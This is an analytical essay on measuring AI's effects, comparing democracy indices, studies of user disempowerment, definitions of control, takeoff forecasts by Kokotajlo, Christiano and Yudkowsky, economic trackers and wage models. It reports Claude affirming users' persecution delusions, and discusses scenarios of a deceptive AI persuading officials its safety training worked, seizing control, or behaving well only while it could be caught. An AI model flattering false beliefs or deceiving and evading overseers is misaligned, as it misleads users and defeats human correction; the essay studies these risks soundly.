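Political scientists already measure who has power over governments. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, free speech, checks on the executive and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the population-weighted world average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak of 0.39 and is back at its 1978 level. About 74% of people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005.

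The index measures how people share power among themselves. A country with fair elections, a free press and independent courts could still score well if AI drafted every law and legislators passed them unread. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would score close to zero, even though a human made all the important decisions. Ordinary people could lose their influence to either a dictator or machines, so a forecaster who cares about that influence needs to track both how people share power and how much control humans keep.

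V-Dem's definition of democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, not just on paper. Experts could therefore give a lower score to a country that AI really ran, but only if they noticed that it did. If AI ruled through agenda control, they might see very little evidence of it.

The recent decline in democracy is also poor evidence that AI is taking control, because the decline began almost two decades before chatbots became popular. If AI made governments less dependent on their citizens, the index might eventually fall further, but it would not show how much of the fall was due to AI.

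### How AI affects people's own judgment

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects individual judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. By the paper's definition, an AI disempowers someone to the extent that it leads them to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

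A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They had a Claude model rate that potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that spies or relatives were persecuting them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

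Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs. They consider this a lower bound because people seldom come back to report a mistake.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. This is a problem for GDP-B, which would probably count many of these conversations as benefits.

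The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet it. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI or the mix of users had changed.

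The study also doesn't treat dependence as harmful in itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still get where they want to go. That approach is sensible for one person. But if AI gave everyone excellent advice and everyone followed it without thinking, the measure would show almost nothing wrong, even though people might no longer be able to manage without AI.

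Experiments suggest that many people adopt an AI's answers with hardly any scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In their first study, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online attempted seven puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In their research, people accepted incorrect AI answers about 80% of the time.

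That last figure comes from The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, which describes a separate experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44% to 3%. When the researchers paid people for good answers, accuracy rose to only 16%. The experiment shows that people often don't check AI's answers, but it doesn't show that AI makes their everyday decisions worse, because they usually have access to better models outside the laboratory.

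More accurate AI could create a different problem by reducing shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members add to a shared stock of knowledge when they learn things for their own use. If AI gives them good advice, they have less reason to learn, and the shared stock shrinks. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people in the model better off, but very accurate AI agents do more harm than good. This result depends on the assumption that shared knowledge needs continual human learning to sustain it, which is less convincing if AI can do research itself.

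### What it means to be in control

One objection to tracking control is that the word is too vague. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) agree that much of the literature never defines it, and they define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly within reach and to achieve them reliably. Results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, don't count, and neither do results that come from luck, such as winning the lottery.

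They divide control into four parts, which can be illustrated by a city that wants clean water. Its residents must be able to choose that goal and change it later. Someone has to test the water, decide what it needs and treat it. The treatment plant needs enough capacity to handle a flood. And the contractor running the plant has to care enough about clean water not to skimp on chlorine to save money.

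A measure of human control is specific enough to reveal problems that a count of decisive coalitions would miss, because people can lose control even if AI doesn't gain any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. Judges still make every ruling and no AI has gained a vote, but the courts have become worse at finding the truth.

People may also be able to keep control of what matters without controlling AI. Most definitions of losing control concern people's ability to oversee or restrain AI systems. Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can still get what they want, such as a reliable supply of food. On this view, the number of AI decisions that people approve or override may be the wrong thing to track.

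People can do well without controlling everything they depend on, as farmers do when they grow food without controlling the weather. But the weather doesn't have goals. If an AI system ran the food supply and nobody could overrule it, people would eat well only as long as its goals kept matching theirs. Years of plentiful food would be weak evidence that the goals would continue to match. As AI systems become more capable, people's ability to reliably control anything else depends more on being able to correct or replace those systems.

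Some of the vagueness remains, because Chin and colleagues leave it to the context to determine what counts as "plausible" or "reliable". They also stress that control depends on whose goals are considered. For example, AI surveillance might give a government more control while its citizens lose some. An index of control would therefore need a list of people and goals, and choosing that list would raise the same problems as choosing the weights in a welfare index.

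### Could people take control back?

People often willingly delegate decisions to experts such as accountants and doctors, and are usually better off for it. Boudreaux says that AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. A measure that counted every decision by AI as a loss would count a lot of useful help as harm.

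Whether people could take the decisions back is more informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment don't explain how the loss would become permanent if AI were at least minimally aligned.

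In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three possible reasons why people might struggle to take back control from AI. AI systems that held power would have to agree to return it. People might no longer have the skills to take over. Removing AI could also be extremely costly and complicated once it was part of thousands of decision-making processes. Each step towards that point might have been sensible and voluntary, even if nobody would have chosen the result.

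There is a little evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills. *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes an experiment where people used an AI assistant on mathematics problems for about ten minutes and then lost access to it. They then solved fewer problems, and those who had asked the AI for direct solutions did worst. This could reflect reduced effort more than lost ability, and a ten-minute experiment can't show whether people would recover with practice.

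Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. A hospital, for example, could run one ward without its AI tools for a day and record how much longer the work took and how many mistakes the staff made. Repeating this every year would show whether the hospital was becoming more dependent on the tools. Few other measures of human control show so directly whether lost control could be regained.

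### Resistance and loyal AI

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each loss of influence makes the next one more likely. Jedlička thinks people will organise against changes they dislike, and that this could stall or reverse AI's spread. Fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI arrives.

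Resistance is a good reason not to extend today's trends in a straight line, but it works partly because institutions need people. A strike is much weaker when the employer can run the factory without its workers. People may therefore be best able to resist early on, when there are the fewest signs of a problem.

Other critics doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In an Alignment Forum comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader considers the scenario implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what they intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the idea mainly as a useful way of thinking about misaligned AI and the concentration of power.

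AI that obeyed whoever ran it would remove some of the danger. But if most of it worked for a few companies and governments, everyone else could lose their influence without any AI disobeying an order. A count of decisions by people and by AI might still look reassuring, because every important instruction would come from a person. To notice the problem, forecasters would have to look at who gave the instructions, since a handful of people could come to make decisions that once needed the agreement of millions.

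## How the measure changes predictions of takeoff

Forecasters can track human control to predict when people will lose it, or track output to predict when growth will speed up. The choice of measure matters if these events happen years apart. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that they easily could, and that there is a good chance people would lose control first.

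He wants to forecast the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It might come when a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier. He thinks people are more likely to lose this influence gradually than in a single day.

### Two effects with different lags

The point of no return and faster growth would both be effects of AI capability, but perhaps of different capabilities, and each would follow after a delay:

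Point of no return = year the dangerous capability arrives + years it takes to do its damage

Faster growth = year the useful capability arrives + years it takes to spread through the economy

Suppose AI that can automate much of the economy arrives in 2028 and takes six years to spread, so growth speeds up in 2034. Suppose also that AI that can outmanoeuvre governments arrives in 2030 and needs only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2031, three years before growth speeds up, even though the AI that can automate the economy arrived first. If businesses could adopt that AI in one year instead of six, growth would speed up in 2029 and give people two years' warning.

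Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects the two events to come together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. He also rejects a common argument that transformative AI must be more than five years away because it would otherwise be visible in GDP already. He compares using GDP to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict fossil fuel use. In both cases, the forecast tries to predict a cause from an effect that arrives late.

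### How people could lose control first

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on price, because new AI capabilities tend to be very expensive at first. A political faction might pay $1 million a day to run one brilliant strategist, but no company would pay that to replace an accountant. AI could therefore change who holds power before it is cheap enough to change the economy. Wars and political struggles, such as Hernán Cortés's two-year conquest of Mexico, can also be quicker than industrial change, which requires new products and factories.

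An AI whose safety training had failed might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that the training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Kokotajlo expects that many respected people would already be saying so.

In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reaches the market. AI could also become so good at persuasion that public debate breaks down and societies can no longer agree on how to manage the technology. GDP might hardly change in either scenario.

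Research could also speed up so much that by the time businesses have deployed one generation of AI, laboratories have built several better ones, including a dangerous one. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of AI's economic value will come from outside research, even after AI outperforms people at everything. This doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's scenario, because automated research could add little to GDP and still produce a system that nobody can control.

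These scenarios show that the order is uncertain, but not how likely each one is. We could just as easily list scenarios in which growth comes first, such as one where a government tightly controls dangerous systems while companies sell safe ones everywhere. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

### The European conquests

Kokotajlo cites the rise of the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. But world output was still close to its ancient trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 it was too late for other societies to prevent Western dominance.

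Christiano objected to this precedent, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. One problem with the precedent is that growth had already started to speed up. World population grew by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.18% between 1500 and 1700. In Britain the rate nearly tripled, to 0.39%. Someone tracking the leading countries instead of the whole world would have had some warning.

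Much of the conquest also came later. Britain took most of India after 1757, and European powers divided up most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, when industrial growth was well under way. The precedent is strongest for the Americas. The Aztecs lost their empire in 1521, and even an accurate estimate of world output would not have helped them predict it.

### Two definitions of a slow takeoff

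Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo prefers to ask what the world is like in the period leading up to the point of no return. On his definition, a takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn;
- the most important AI systems differ from one another, so they don't all share the same flaw;
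- many people are worried about AI;
- several projects are close to the lead, not just one or two;
- the world has already become strange, with new technologies changing what governments and companies can do.

A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that influential people are not taken by surprise when an important capability arrives.

Kokotajlo gives two cases where his definition and Christiano's give different results. In the first, companies invent very profitable AI but need years to deploy it around the world. People see the research accelerating, experience several alarming failures and become deeply worried. A deceptive AI then takes control before the earlier inventions have reached most of the economy. Growth eventually jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. The takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition, since people had plenty of warning, but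 fast by Christiano's.

In the second case, a government takes over the country's largest computing centers and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, far too much for most jobs. But the AI is capable enough to neutralize its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. High costs and remaining restrictions hold the economy back, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, but people have almost no time to react.

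The two cases call for opposite responses. In the first, a government that waited for GDP to rise would waste years it could have used to prepare. In the second, gradual growth would reassure the government after it had already lost control.

### Is GDP still better than the alternatives?

Some might object that every measure is imperfect and that GDP is at least concrete and easy to look up. Kokotajlo replies that it is better to start with a definition that captures what matters and then make it precise. That is reasonable for someone thinking about strategy, but it makes forecasts hard to check. Two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether there had been enough warnings for the takeoff to count as slow, whereas with Christiano's definition they could settle the question from annual GDP figures.

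Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any disaster. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it may also have the skills needed for at least one route to disaster. The 30% figure is illustrative, but the weak-links argument supports the general point, since output might rise only modestly even if AI took over a third of the economy.

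Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than world GDP. Investors pay today for profits they expect later, so share prices can rise years before GDP does. But share prices can also rise in a bubble, and they measure expected profits rather than danger.

### Later replies

In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the Alignment Forum version of the essay, Matthew Barnett adds that a major new technology can slow growth at first. He cites research on steam engines, electric motors and computers, which were expensive to adopt and required firms to reorganise. The data center boom has probably raised growth in the United States so far, but a temporary rise caused by construction would be just as misleading to a forecaster watching for the effects of the AI itself.

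About a year after writing the essay, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano's main reason was that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products. They could then deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one appears. Christiano therefore expects the second lag to shrink. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

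Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, debated the question with Paul Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky expects "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He thinks regulation will keep AI from changing the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that nearly all the delay after that is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference.

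Yudkowsky also doubts that smaller failures will give much warning. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because people would probably catch it if it didn't, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything. A small improvement in its abilities could therefore cause a large change in its behaviour.

Christiano argues that before there is any extremely powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already be transforming the economy. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano thinks this comparison is misleading because companies are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. He therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

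World growth of about 3% in 2026 fits both views. Christiano doesn't expect an acceleration until AI is considerably more capable, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect one at all. If growth reached 10% and kept rising while people were still firmly in control, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view. But if he is right, nobody will be able to confirm it from GDP in time to be useful.

A takeoff could also have both fast and slow parts. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that some of these feedback loops might take five to 20 years rather than a few months. Someone tracking output might therefore see nothing unusual in the first few months of a transition, even if someone tracking capability saw explosive growth.

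### Capable AI and ordinary growth

Forecasts of capability and output can be far apart even when the same people make both, as one survey shows. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

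The researchers described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

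On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%, which implies a 61% chance of at least moderate progress. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, compared with an average of 2.4% for the five years to 2025.

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Current beliefs, 2025–29 | Current beliefs, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
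| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Some summaries of the survey give 3.5% for the rapid scenario, which is the economists' median for the late 2040s. Others give about 4%, the rounded figure for experts in general in Karger and colleagues' abstract. The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are less informative about the effects of very capable AI, because AI might not reach the rapid scenario until 2030.

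If the economists are right about the rapid scenario, AI could outperform people at most tasks in 2030 without GDP taking off by 2050. Output growing 3.5% a year takes 20 years to double. The top of the AI experts' typical 80% range for the late 2040s is 9.3%, barely enough for output to double in eight years. Davidson's definition depends on what AI could readily automate, so by that definition takeoff would have been well under way two decades earlier.

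The economists' most common reason for expecting such modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. The researchers had told everyone that regulation or social norms could delay the use of capable AI, so low growth doesn't contradict the scenario.

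Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. The survey fits this description fairly well. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025. That is a large fall, and the researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, but it is still far from full automation.

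Other measures would change more than GDP growth. The economists expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023. The top tenth's share was last that high in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some of the people who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would still mean much, because they weren't sure that it would include economic activity in space or that the United States would still exist.

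The forecasts are very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they combined people's full ranges of forecasts, although some experts expected much more. The combined distribution therefore can't show how likely those experts think growth of 30% is. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference.

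The long-run growth forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, more than about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore resolve only a small part of that disagreement.

### Nordhaus's tests and Stanford's tracker

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for the approach of an "economic singularity", meaning a rapid and lasting rise in growth driven by information technology and AI. He concluded that it was not near. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched AI indicators that included an updated version of his tests. It called this the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

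Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of the six tests the researchers kept.

| Nordhaus's test | Kept? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can easily replace workers across the economy | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | Better technology should get more output from the same labour and capital |
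| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | More income should go to the owners of machines and less to workers |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | The ratio could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes | AI needs chips and software |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | No | Nobody publishes regular estimates, though the lab plans to use GDP-B |

Nordhaus's fourth test, a rising ratio of capital to output, is ambiguous. The ratio might rise at first, if capital builds up before it raises output much, but it would probably fall later as each machine produced more. In the AK model, output is A times capital, so the ratio is 1 ÷ A. If A rose from 0.4 to 1.6 while growth exploded, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 0.6, which the test would wrongly treat as evidence against a takeoff.

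The researchers added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. Interest rates could give an early signal because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. But rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing.

Another addition is to trace each dollar spent on a product back through the supply chain and calculate how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and the machines themselves without paid human labour. This share is close to a direct test for Binder's industrial explosion.

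For each indicator, the researchers estimate the trend up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and how much the series normally varies around it. They then simulate how the series could have moved after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare a one-year average of the real data with the simulations. The evidence is "strong" if that average is at or above the 95th percentile and "mild" if it is between the 80th and 95th. The indicator counts as evidence against a transformation if the average is at or below the 20th percentile, and as neutral otherwise.

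The results from July 1, 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information technology as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, productivity and labour productivity; growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and the highest such share for any industry |

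The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Its earlier count, for May, had seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong (*AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). Only the result for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild.

Even the two strong results are weak evidence about AI because the baseline is 2010. Suppose a share stood at 40% in 2010, had been rising by 0.2 points a year and rarely strayed more than a point from its trend. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 43.2% in 2026, far above simulations centred on 40%. The tracker would record strong evidence even though the trend had not changed since AI arrived. Both strong indicators are continuing long upward trends, though the researchers chose the baseline partly because they consider a persistent trend meaningful.

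Some positive results should also appear by chance. A series that had stayed around its 2010 level would have a 20% chance of counting as mild or strong, so 12 such series would produce 2.4 of these results on average. The tracker has six, which is more than chance would suggest but much less impressive than it sounds to say that half of the indicators point to a transformation.

The researchers chose direct economic measures over "leading, speculative indicators", so the tracker is a sensible test of whether explosive growth has begun. But it can't show how close the world is to Kokotajlo's point of no return, because all 12 indicators could still be neutral in the year the world passes it.

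### Young workers

Employment among young people may respond to AI before total output does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll data to track 25,000 American firms and ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to April 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and rose by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. For workers of all ages, employment rose in both groups, by 1.1% in the most exposed and 2.0% in the least exposed.

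Employment of young workers fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior workers, but doesn't prove it. A Danish study found a similar decline that was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI, and another study suggests that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

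People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the workers in the sample, so even a serious loss of jobs among them would barely change total employment, and a forecaster watching only the total would miss it.

### Proofs with almost no weight in GDP

The gap between capability and output is clearest in AI's progress in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's most famous open problem. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and it had been open since the late 1970s.

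Hardly any of this shows up in GDP. The companies' spending on computing may count, but a proof that anyone can read for free has no price. Even the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis is about 0.000003% of a year's US output.

That low weight is partly fair, because a breakthrough can be intellectually important without being useful. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens a proof by an Anthropic model that overturned two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that the number of steps a computer needs to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of length n must grow roughly as n². The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead.

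The proofs are much better evidence than GDP of what AI can do next. A system that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades may also help design better algorithms, including those used to build AI. But mathematics suits AI training unusually well, and the best public models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on ordinary research tasks. Forecasters would probably expect takeoff too soon if they tracked only mathematics, and would miss this progress if they tracked only GDP.

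### Where each measure stands

Soto and colleagues expect productivity and total employment to respond only after companies have invested in AI and adopted it. They judged in July 2026 that the United States was still in the buildout phase.

They suggest three signs that AI is having a broader effect: lasting changes in employment for the groups most exposed to AI, the first productivity gains from investment in AI, and productivity growth in the most exposed industries pulling further ahead of growth elsewhere. None of these would be a takeoff by Christiano's or Cotra's definition, but they might appear years before one.

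Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing quickly, but that most American firms still use AI only lightly or not at all. Wider use could therefore have a large economic effect even if AI stopped improving, and today's output figures are a poor measure of what today's AI could do.

In the table below, the thresholds for output and capability come from published definitions. The energy threshold comes from Binder's model of the first doubling after full automation. The other measures have no agreed thresholds, so those entries are suggestions.

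| Measure | Latest reading | Early or late? | What would count as takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World output | The OECD expects growth of 3.2% in 2026 | Late | A doubling in four years, or growth of 20 to 30% a year |
| US output | Annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 | Late, and noisy from quarter to quarter | The same rates, sustained for several years |
| Energy | US energy use growing at its usual pace and electricity generation slightly faster (July 2026) | After capability; possibly before output | Energy production growing about 17% a year |
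| Production without workers | Capital's highest share along any supply chain is flat (July 2026) | Rises as robots replace workers | A share close to 100% in several basic industries |
| AI computing capacity | Growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | Early | No growth rate is enough without evidence of what the chips can do |
| AI capability | Record of 174 on Epoch's index; tasks that take people about a week | Early | AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (the start) and then all of them (the end) |
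| Jobs for young people | Down 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations, from November 2022 to April 2026 | Between capability and output | Similar losses among older workers and in total employment |
| Welfare | Chatbots worth $183 billion a year to American users (July 2026) | Surveys are quick, but broad estimates are late | Lifetime utility growing about 7% a year, compared with 2.3% from 1940 to 2024 |
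| Human control | No agreed index | Could change before or after output | People can no longer overrule or replace the AI systems they depend on |

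## How the measure changes estimates of harm and the verdict on a transition

Two people could agree on everything AI will do over the next 20 years and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm, because they measure progress differently. For example, if AI makes phone scams more convincing, families may buy software to screen their calls. Someone who judges AI by output would count that spending as growth, while someone who judges it by welfare would count it as a cost.

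### Products that people would pay to get rid of

A product can raise GDP even if its users would be better off without it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much damage such products might do, using an experiment on social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Students wanted about $53 on average to stay off TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else kept using it. But they would have paid about $19 to have everyone, including themselves, stay off.

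Acemoglu treats the $53 as the product's contribution to GDP and the $19 as the harm it does. That makes 36 cents of harm for each dollar of GDP (19 ÷ 53). If manipulative AI products added 2% to GDP, the loss of welfare would be

2% × 0.36 = 0.72%

GDP-B would count the $53 as a benefit, since its surveys assume that everyone else keeps the product.

Critics object to Acemoglu's inputs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that he gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that bad new products will outweigh good ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) adds that people seem to use image generators like Midjourney because they are fun, not because they feel they have to when their friends do.

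The critics are right that this calculation can't show whether AI is harmful overall, and Acemoglu leaves new products out of his main productivity estimate. To find out whether chatbots do this kind of harm, researchers could ask users how much they would pay for everyone to stop using chatbots, as the social media experiment did in its second question.

### Why output can soar while wages don't

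Most people live on wages, so falling wages are an obvious sign of harm. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AGI can do all useful work given enough computing power, and where computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as live theatre, is supplementary. Companies eventually automate all the bottlenecks, but they may leave some supplementary work to people because it isn't worth the computing power.

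A worker is then worth the computing power they save. If companies automate some of every kind of work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all its workers, and A is what each unit of computing power produces. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Wages stay at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, however large the economy becomes.

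Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain. At the lower figure, replacing 4 billion workers would take 4 × 10²⁵ operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²², or 1/4,000 of that amount. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the required level around 2032, when labour's share would be about half. By 2036 the share would be below 1%. These dates only illustrate the formula, since they assume that AGI arrives in time and uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

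A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But this assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also needed land, they would have to outbid the companies using AGI for it.

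In a note on full automation, Trammell shows how much depends on such details. Almost every economic model predicts that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall. The table applies three of Trammell's formulas to an economy with one unit of labour (L), where the effective quantity of machines (M) grows from 1 to 100.

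| How machines and workers combine | Output formula | Change in output | Change in wages | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can replace people but still help them a little | (√M + √L)² | × 30 | × 5.5 | 50% → 9% |
| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | M + L | × 50 | None | 50% → 1% |
| Perfect substitutes, with land or other resources in short supply | √(M + L) | × 7 | Down 86% | 25% → 0.5% |

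A forecaster who saw output rise sevenfold in the last case might call the transition a success, although wages had fallen by 86%.

Trammell thinks the shortage of natural resources has only a weak effect on wages for now, because only a small share of income is spent on them. But wages could also fall because investors move their money. Suppose a haulage company can buy either trucks that need drivers or trucks that drive themselves. As self-driving trucks improve, the company buys fewer of the other kind, so its drivers have less equipment to work with. In a simple version of Trammell's model, where workers and their equipment earn equal shares, each doubling in the productivity of fully automated capital halves wages. Wages would rise instead if the technology that helps workers improved just as fast.

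The speed of automation also affects wages. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), faster automation raises wage growth up to a certain speed, because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond that speed it slows wage growth, and beyond a second threshold wages stop growing. Physical work could delay this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that if automating it takes far more computing power than automating office work, people could keep some of the bottleneck jobs for a long time. Labour would then keep part of the income.

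Averages can also hide sudden losses. In Restrepo's model, wages change gradually if computing power limits the pace of automation. If progress in algorithms limits it instead, pay in an occupation drops abruptly when AI learns the last task that only those workers could do. People in occupations that AI can't yet do may meanwhile earn more than ever, so average wages could hold up while pay collapsed in one occupation after another.

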